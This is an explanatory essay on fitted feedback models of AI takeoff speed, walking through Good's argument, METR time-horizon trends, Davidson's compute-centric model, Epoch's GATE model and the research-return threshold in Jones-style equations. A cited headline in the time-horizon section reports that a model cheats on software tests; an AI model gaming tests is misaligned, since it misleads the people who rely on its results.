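# Semi-mechanistic models of AI takeoff: fitted feedback models between abstract theory and trend extrapolation

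## Two ways to forecast AI takeoff, and the models built between them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being very useful for part of the world's intellectual work to matching people at nearly all of it, and then to far surpassing them. Published estimates of its length range from a few months to decades. The length matters partly because, as Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, very rapid progress could outpace research on making AI safe, and society could lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much stronger ones arrive.

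Estimates of how long takeoff will last depend on how its start and end are defined. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as driverless cars might meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% the transformation would already be well under way. An older convention, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Two forecasters who predict one year and three years may therefore agree, if they are measuring different periods.

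Forecasters have two established methods for predicting AI takeoff. They can reason from a general argument about intelligence, or they can fit a curve to past measurements of AI and extend it. A semi-mechanistic model combines elements of both. Its equations describe what causes what, as a theory does, and its builders estimate at least some of their parameters from data.

### Good's argument and the step it skips

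The statistician I. J. Good made the classic theoretical argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

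The argument's force comes from repetition, which Good left implicit, as Ord notes. The first machine builds a second that is better at everything, including machine design, the second builds a third, and so on. Good derives, without data, that once AI is good enough at AI research, the product of the research becomes one of its inputs.

Good doesn't derive the size of each improvement, and his premises can hold whether capability explodes or levels off. If every machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability rises more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. But if each improvement is half as large as the last, because the easiest ideas are found first, the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

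Good's argument about machines designing machines also gives no basis for predicting when an ultraintelligent machine will arrive. He still thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

Elsewhere in technology, improvements do get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

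In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky was far more sympathetic to Good, but he also thought this missing quantity was the key issue. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much better at thinking an AI becomes by spending its thinking on improving itself. He compared it to the chain reaction in Enrico Fermi's atomic pile, built in Chicago in 1942, where each fission released neutrons that could cause further fissions. Such a reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi had calculated beforehand at which layer of uranium bricks the pile would cross the threshold. Yudkowsky thought nobody could do the same for AI, because nobody understood the space of possible minds the way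 Fermi understood uranium.

### The time horizon and the line through it

The pile also illustrates a weakness of trend extrapolation. Someone who had watched only the neutron counter, and expected the same pattern to continue, would not have known what another layer of bricks might do.

The best-known measure used to extrapolate AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a certain type of file, which takes a person three seconds, to programming jobs that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then gave AI models the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons at an 80% success rate are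 four to six times shorter. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Plotted by release date on a logarithmic scale, the horizons fall close to a straight line, which means they double at a steady rate, every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

A working month has about 167 hours, which is about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings. If the trend continues at 207 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon a little under four years after o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted their line through all the models instead of starting from o3, which lay above the line, and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for AI that can do month-long software tasks.

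This forecast has an advantage over Good's argument because it gives a date that events can prove wrong. But the fit gives no reason why the line should stay straight. The doubling time summarizes six years in which people did nearly all of the research. If AI takes over the research, the process that produced the trend will have changed. Chip density, for example, followed a straight line for decades, but the industry kept adding researchers throughout. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars leave out future changes in the trend. They say that automating AI research is more likely to speed it up, and that the scaling of computation could slow it down.

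There are now signs of such a change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the firm was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

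Ramez Naam disputes METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. In that data, the tasks AI can manage are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than people extending the chart had predicted. His complaint and METR's finding can both be true, since METR measured tasks that are easy to check and Naam is talking about messy ones.

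Meanwhile, METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored at least 16 hours. METR distrusts numbers in that range because only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A forecaster who relies only on the fitted line also can't tell whether it will steepen or flatten, because it doesn't account for AI's effect on research.

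### Writing the loop down

Semi-mechanistic models put that account into equations, and nearly all of them share one feedback loop. AI systems do some of the work of AI research, alongside people. This extra effort produces better algorithms and training methods, which modellers group together as "software". Better software, combined with computation, gives more capable AI, which adds still more research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues take up a question about this loop that Good didn't ask, which is how much the next generation of models improves if one generation improves by a given amount.

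Modellers combine software and hardware into a single measure, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. If today's algorithms need a tenth as much computation as older ones to reach the same capability, each calculation now counts as ten. A company that also does a hundred times as many calculations has a thousand times the effective compute. Modellers count these factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. In this example, software contributes one OOM and hardware two, for a total of three.

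The strength of each link in the loop is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more research effort makes software improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the effort speeds up improvement by about 41%. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% better software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI makes software improve 0.5% faster, then a 1% gain in software makes software improve 0.4% faster. Bloom and colleagues found an opposing effect in chips, where each advance makes the next one harder. Whether AI progress feeds on itself or fades depends on the balance between this feedback and the rising difficulty, so one could in principle measure Good's missing step.

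Many of the inputs are uncertain, so modellers use Monte Carlo sampling. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI must still gain between 2 and 6 OOMs of effective compute, at a speed between 0.5 and 2 OOMs a year. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates how many years the gain would take, and repeats this thousands of times. The answers can range from one year (2 OOMs at 2 a year) to twelve (6 OOMs at 0.5 a year), and the forecaster can report their median and spread. Davidson sampled many more inputs than this and got a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5, counting only runs that reached full automation by 2100. Such a spread reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs rather than measurement error, so if the input ranges are guesses, the spread is also a guess.

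### From Solomonoff to the models of 2026

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a small model of this kind forty years ago. It consists of two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, including machines, scaled so that it starts at 1. $R$ is the rate of spending on AI, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the left equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy artificial researchers. In the right equation, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff took $A = 0.1733$ from data showing that the cost of computing was halving about every four years.

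Solomonoff then tried different levels of spending. With $R = 1$, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole starting community in one year at starting prices, $c$ becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the middle case.

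That infinity comes from the form of the equations, in which a researcher speeds up progress by the same proportion however far costs have already fallen. Any positive spending leads to it, and the measured four-year figure only helps determine when. If progress gets hard enough as costs fall, the infinity disappears.

Economists have modelled that difficulty. In 1995 Charles Jones published a growth theory in which ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines take over tasks, including research. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarise the result in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, growth could speed up or even become infinite under certain conditions, but a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the whole economy.

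Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Bio Anchors" used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Davidson's 2023 model combined her estimate of the computation required with the economists' equations for research and automation. With the same distribution over training requirements, his median date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043 and hers was 2053. Part of the ten-year difference comes from AI speeding up its own development, and part from other changes, such as a higher ceiling on spending.

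The number of such models has grown quickly since. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson studied the software loop on its own, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its AI Futures Model around METR's time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues' elasticity models followed in September 2026, a month after Ord's critique of the mathematics behind much of this work.

All these modellers hope to combine a theory's explanations with a trend's numbers, but they could also end up with the weaknesses of both. One criticism is that data don't constrain the parameters that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest unknowns as how fast software improves inside the AI companies, how those companies divide their research spending among people, data and computation, and how much AI itself contributes to technical advances. A modeller who lacks these numbers has to guess them, and the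 model still produces a precise-looking date. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think explosive growth quite plausible, warn that predicting it means applying economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has validated them.

The other charge is that modellers fix the conclusion when they choose the equations. Solomonoff's infinity is a small example, and Ord finds a larger one in the recent models, which commonly make the growth of software proportional to some power of its current level. In such equations, any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that other simple equations give faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. Modellers who start from powers will think this middle case vanishingly unlikely, but Ord argues that this judgment comes mostly from the form they assumed. Better measurements would do much to answer the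 charge about parameters, but they may help much less with this one, since the same past data can fit both kinds of equation.

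## Compute-centric models: how much more computing power, and how fast it arrives

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective compute gap by the growth rate of effective compute in the world's largest training run. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts eight years. Most of his Full Takeoff Model is about why this growth rate won't stay fixed. AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work can help develop AI that does the rest, and investors who see what it earns will spend more on it.

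In his terms, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year of making that a priority. To automate the task, they also need the computing power to run enough copies to replace the people doing it. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. AGI may consist of many specialised systems.

His clock therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he guesses that AI's abilities will take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, but that actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95%, provided the AI does what people want. New technologies spread slowly, and workers and firms that stand to lose will resist.

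### The finishing line, from Bio Anchors

Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, if experts had had a few years to experiment with it. The only effect of better algorithms is then to reduce that amount. He starts from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, whose median for transformative AI was $10^{35}$ operations. In his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he adds one order of magnitude because he thinks AGI is harder, which gives $10^{36}$. The largest training run he knew of in mid-2022 had used about $3 \times 10^{24}$, more than eleven orders of magnitude less. Yudkowsky rejects the biological comparisons in Cotra's report because brains and AI systems use computation so differently.

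Cotra's range is very wide, partly because nobody knows what horizon length AGI training needs. Horizon length is her term for how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a moment is enough. For running a research project it might be months, and each training example would then require vastly more computing power.

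### The effective compute gap

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence falls into two conflicting groups, and his guess lies between them.

Evidence from AI itself suggests a wide gap. Davidson estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. Having used both, he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language-based tasks to performing all of them, a gap of 5 OOMs. He also used a forecast by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of benchmarks. In that forecast, mastering the hardest benchmark takes 4 to 5 OOMs more training compute than mastering the easiest. The *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this to 3 because training methods had become more efficient,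 then adds 2 because jobs in the economy vary more than language benchmarks do. Neither adjustment is based on a measurement, and the second alone multiplies the estimated compute gap by 100.

Horizon length could widen the gap further. If a system can learn a fifth of all tasks from one-second examples but needs year-long examples for the rest, that difference alone would add about 7.5 OOMs, since a year has about 30 million seconds.

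Comparisons of brains suggest a much narrower gap. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger also needs ten times the data, and so about a hundred times the training computation, which makes the gap 2 OOMs. The gap shrinks to 1 OOM if the relevant range is only IQ 70 to 125. The calculation treats a correlation among people as if brain size caused the whole difference, then extends it far beyond any human brain. Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically". Comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many neurons, also gives a gap of 1 or 2 OOMs.

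The two groups differ because the brain comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, while AI's abilities are very uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which somebody with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. If AI is far better at some tasks than others, it may automate the easiest fifth of tasks long before the hardest ones, which would make the gap wide. Davidson finds this persuasive and gives the differences between AI's abilities in different domains a weight of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for human brains and 2 for animals.

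He also gives a 4 to the argument that the gap is narrow because automating part of a job is awkward. An AI might be able to write a presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. Someone would have to produce that plan, and the firm may find it easier to wait for an AI that can do the whole job. If most jobs are like this, AI will do little of the economy's work until shortly before it can do nearly all of it.

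The training requirement for AGI also limits the gap. Davidson thought that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need at least $10^{27}$ operations, because the systems of the time were so far from that level. The gap therefore can't exceed 9 OOMs if AGI needs $10^{36}$, and his best guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if AGI needs only $10^{30}$.

The model also needs a training requirement for every level of automation between and below these two points. For convenience, Davidson set the distance from 1% of tasks to 20% at half that from 20% to 100%, although he believes the two are about equal or that the first is larger. Equal distances would have ruled out many wide gaps between 20% and 100%, because they would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already do far more than 1% of the world's cognitive work. AI revenue at the time, which he estimated at $10–100 billion a year, suggested that it couldn't.

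### Eight years, if AI never helps

Three quantities multiply together to give the effective compute in the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Their growth rates therefore add up. Davidson first estimates each one from human effort alone, as if developers used AI only for demonstrations. He expects investors and governments to "wake up" to AI's value before takeoff begins, and then to spend as fast as the supply of chips and experts allows. He sets this wake-up at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

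Spending on the largest run can grow in two ways. The world can make more chips, and Davidson expects output to grow by about 22% a year. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he bases this on the chipmaker TSMC's revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20–45% a year. Developers can also put a larger share of existing chips into one run. Davidson thinks this share could double or triple each year (his figures differ from passage to passage) until the largest run uses about a tenth of the world's computation. Growth this fast would soon reach that limit, and he expects it to add only 1 or 2 OOMs if takeoff begins after 2030.

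For hardware, Davidson fits a growth model of the kind Jones introduced, in which each advance takes more research than the last. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by 5.4% a year, and the computation a dollar buys from graphics processors grew by 28% a year. Each doubling of cumulative spending therefore came with about 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. This is the best-measured part of the model, though the estimate varies by period, from about 7 doublings for 1970–2008 to 4.3 for 2008–2018. Davidson expects annual research spending to grow by 17% a year after the wake-up, but the cumulative total already includes decades of spending, so it takes about eight years for the total to grow even 10% a year. In a short takeoff, extra spending on chip research therefore comes too late to have much effect.

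The software estimate rests on much weaker data. OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 52% a year. Besiroglu estimated research input in computer vision from the number of people publishing papers, and Davidson put its growth at 20% a year after inflation. Dividing the efficiency growth rate by the research growth rate gives 2.5 doublings of software for each doubling of research. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can test against every day than on something nobody has built. With research growing by 25% a year, software doubles about every 2.2 years.

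Together, these rates initially add about 0.7 OOMs a year to the largest training run, then about 0.4 once the share of chips stops rising. Davidson averages this to 0.5, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years to close. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years, because the increase in the share of chips covers half of it.

### From eight years to twelve, and from twelve to five

When Davidson replaces this arithmetic with a simulation, still without any help from AI, takeoff lengthens to about twelve years. Several frictions contribute to the delay. The simulation keeps track of the whole stock of chips, which grows more slowly than annual production when production speeds up. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Returns to research also fall as hardware and software approach their physical limits. (An appendix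 to the *Takeoff speeds report* has 14 years for the same scenario, and 12.5 if one counts only tasks in hardware and software research.)

The next step is to let AI do some of the research. In the simplest version of Davidson's equations, the research input to software in a year is

$$I = L^{\,1-f}\, C^{\,f}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is the effective compute running AI researchers, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI does. When $f$ is 0, only people count, and when $f$ is 1, only AI does. In between, $f$ is an elasticity: 1% more computation adds $f$% to research. Suppose the human effort grows by 25% a year and the effective compute by 100%. With a tenth of the tasks automated, total research grows by 32.5% a year, and with half of them automated, by 62.5%. AI's contribution overtakes the 25% growth in human effort when AI does about a quarter of the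 tasks.

This version makes it too easy to compensate for tasks that AI can't do. In the full model, Davidson lets the remaining human tasks hold back the whole. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running huge numbers of AIs on the automated half helps further, but only up to a ceiling, which he guesses is another factor of four. In general, automating a share $x$ of the tasks multiplies output by something between

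$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{3}$$

depending on how many AIs are running. For 20% of tasks the range is about 1.25 to 2, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. The exponent 3 comes from Davidson's guess at how poorly one task can substitute for another.

Better software feeds back into research in two ways. It makes the next training run more powerful, so AI can do more kinds of task, and it lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on tasks it can already do. Better hardware has the same two effects, but only after factories make the new chips. In Davidson's model, part of hardware research also depends on laboratories and equipment, which AI can't replace. Automation also increases the third component, spending, because it raises the world's output and spending on chips grows with output. This loop is weaker because about half of economic output in his equations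 depends on physical capital, so AI's effect on spending overtakes that of rising human investment only at about 45% automation.

Including automation shortens takeoff from about twelve years to five. Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median results of Davidson's later simulations, software doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and about every ten weeks one year before. World output also eventually doubles in less than a year, but Davidson thinks this is too fast because he left out the delays in putting AI to use.

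### From five years to three, with uncertain inputs

The five-year result uses Davidson's best guess for every input. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI had programmed the model, and to account for his uncertainty they ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges he chose (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). He linked some inputs, so runs with fast growth in spending on chips usually had fast growth in spending on research too.

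Davidson gives two reasons why the median takeoff in these runs is about three years, down from five. First, some combinations of inputs contradict existing evidence. If AGI needs $10^{30}$ operations and the gap is 6 OOMs, then AI able to do 20% of tasks needs $10^{24}$, and developers had already passed that figure. He discarded any draw implying that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and drew again. The discarded draws tended to have wide gaps, so the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, AI may automate hardware and software research more easily than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all economic tasks, it might already be doing 40% of the research tasks. Allowing for this lowers the median to about three years.

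The first of these steps is one of the few places where evidence about existing AI constrains the forecast, while the second is a judgement about something nobody had measured.

Takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from model runs with a narrow gap in which developers still have plenty of room to increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run. Davidson suggests that one company might buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and do a training run a hundred times larger than any before. If developers scaled up earlier, while AI was still weak, they would already have used up that room.

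Davidson adjusted the simulated results before adopting them as his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, because he thought a sudden jump in ability might carry AI across even a wide gap. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall, because gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks all take time. These changes barely move the median, from 2.9 to 3 years, and mostly affect the extremes, where the simulation is least informative. The 10th percentile falls from 0.8 to 0.3 years, and the 90th rises from 12.5 to 20. Davidson made the changes by eye and called his probabilities "massively in flux".

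The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow because slightly weaker AI will transform the world before extremely capable AI exists. Davidson accepts the premise but thinks it shows only that progress will be continuous, since the weaker AI could come a year before the stronger one or a second before. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. This happens in 74% of the simulations, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, but in only 49% when the median training requirement is $10^{31}$ operations instead of $10^{36}$.

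Davidson expects takeoff to last less than a year on Bostrom's older measure, the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. His rough calculation starts with 20,000 good software researchers who double algorithmic efficiency every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million years. If a tenth of the computers that trained AGI could then run 100 million AI researchers, they would need about two weeks for the next doubling, and Davidson allows a month. The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, which he says might slow progress but probably wouldn't extend takeoff beyond a year.

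### Why AGI comes ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors

Cotra projected steady improvement in software and hardware without accounting for AI's help in improving them, which is the main reason her median date is 2053 and Davidson's is 2043. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, help from AI short of AGI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending on the largest training run brings it forward by about two.

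He also allows developers to make up for a smaller training run by giving AI longer to think. On his numbers, whoever trains AGI will have enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it, far more than anyone needs for research. Developers could stop training earlier and use the spare computation to let a weaker model try a problem many times. Allowing for this trade-off shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years. The effects don't add up to the ten-year difference, partly because some of the frictions he models make the date later.

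If the training requirement for AGI stays at $10^{36}$ operations, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI earlier, because AI able to do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and has more time to speed up research. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore has some reason to expect AGI earlier. Davidson thinks a forecast of AGI after 2060 probably needs both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap.

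### What the answer depends on

To see which inputs most affect the length of takeoff, Davidson moved each one from its conservative value to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement mattered most, followed by the compute gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the return to software research. Next were how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research, and how far extra thinking time can replace training. Epoch AI calls this analysis "superficial", and changing one input at a time can't show how the inputs act together. When they are changed together, takeoff in the middle scenario of the *Takeoff speeds report* lasts 0.4 years with aggressive values and 27 years with conservative ones.

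The two inputs at the top of the list are also among those with the least data behind them.

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | $10^{36}$ operations | Judged: Bio Anchors' median plus 1 OOM |
| Effective compute gap | 4 OOMs | Judged, from AI scaling, brains and the difficulty of partial automation |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 doublings per doubling of research | Measured, from chip research spending and processor prices |
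| Return to software research | 1.25 doublings per doubling of research | Estimated at 2.5 for image recognition, then halved by judgement |
| Growth of chip output after the wake-up | 22% a year | Judged, from chip industry and wartime precedents |
| Growth of research spending after the wake-up | 17% (hardware), 25% (software) | Judged, from growth in these and other fields |
| Largest run's maximum share of world computation | 10% | Judged |
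| How far unautomated tasks hold back the rest | Exponent of 3 in the formula above | Judged, from weakly relevant economic evidence |

Davidson describes his estimates of investment and research returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The equations are still useful because they force the guesses to be consistent with one another. For example, anyone who believes that AGI is fairly easy to train, that weaker AI will be worth trillions of dollars a year, and that decades will separate the two has to explain why that money wouldn't bring AGI sooner. But consistency doesn't determine whether the compute gap is 2 OOMs or 6. Lowering the median training requirement to $10^{31}$ operations, as some of Davidson's critics would, cuts the median takeoff to 1.7 years and moves the median date of full automation to late 2033.

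The model omits two things that could matter as much as its inputs. Its equations leave out data and training environments, so if these grow more slowly than computation, takeoff could be longer than in any of the runs. The model also leaves out investors' response to expected profits. Their spending follows one set of growth rates before the wake-up and another after it, which Davidson calls a "hacky" assumption.

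Epoch AI dealt with investment in a later model, *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025), on which Erdil and Besiroglu worked. Integrated assessment models are best known from climate economics, where they link a model of the climate to a model of the economy so that each affects the other. GATE links AI development to the economy in the same way. Investment pays for more chips and better algorithms, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and allows more investment.

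The loop is close to Davidson's, but GATE calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. Investment depends on how much future output people can gain by consuming less now, and expanding very quickly costs extra. Spending can therefore rise years before automation pays off, without the user setting a wake-up date. This requires a new assumption about how well investors foresee those gains. Users must still choose how much effective compute full automation requires and how much of the work AI can do with less. Data on past investment and growth can help set the model's economic parameters, but they come from economies in which AI had automated very little.

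## The research loop: when better AI software speeds up its own improvement

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes several feedback loops at once, through chips, spending and software. Later work focuses on the software loop because it could run fastest, without waiting for factories to make new chips. If AI did all the research on AI software with a fixed stock of chips, progress might speed up with every improvement or slow down as the easy improvements ran out. In the standard model, which of these happens depends on whether one number, the return to research, is above or below 1.

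### Jones's equation

The model borrows the central equation of Jones's 1995 growth theory:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, $A$ is the level of software, which doubles when the same capability needs half as much computation. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for researcher productivity.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice some pursue the same idea or get in each other's way, so modellers usually set $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the researchers makes progress about 52% faster.

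The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate of software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.4 and the number of researchers never changes, each doubling of software takes 32% longer than the last, and the first ten doublings take about 47 times as long in total as the first one alone.

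### Letting AI supply the researchers

Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. The number of AI researchers that developers can run depends on how much computation they have and how efficiently their software uses it:

$$L = C A$$

Here $C$ is the computation available for running AI researchers. Ord points out that Solomonoff made the same move in 1985, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec later. Putting $CA$ in place of $L$ in Jones's equation gives

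$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, everything depends on the exponent of $A$, the growth exponent $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Better software adds $\lambda$ to it by allowing more AI researchers, and takes away $\beta$ because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if $p$ is above 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be larger than $\beta$. The ratio of the two is the return to research:

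$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The same ratio describes research by people, so one can try to measure it before AI does any research. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, software eventually grows at a constant rate too, with the extra labour exactly offsetting the rising difficulty. At that point software grows $r$ times as fast as research effort. With $r = 1.5$, every doubling of research effort brings 1.5 doublings of software.

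Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. With $r = 1.5$, one doubling of the workforce leads to 1.5 more, so each improvement takes less time than the last. With $r = 0.8$, it leads to only 0.8 of a doubling, and each improvement takes longer. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is $r = 1$.

### Direction and pace

The value of $r$ determines whether the loop speeds up, but the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determines how quickly. Each doubling of software takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

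| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 19% shorter | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% shorter | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7% shorter | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 15% longer | 20 |

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take under six months. Swapping the two values stretches this to 20 months. With the original values, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 months. As with Solomonoff's infinity, something the equation leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

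*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the loop speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

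Growth would be exactly steady only if the work doubled each time, which looks like an unlikely coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near that point anyway by imposing restrictions when it speeds up and relaxing them when it slows, much as governments did with COVID.

A slowing loop can still produce fast progress. In another of their examples, AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of software takes one month. With $r = 0.7$, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that the leading systems currently improve by a comparable amount each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. With $r = 3$, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

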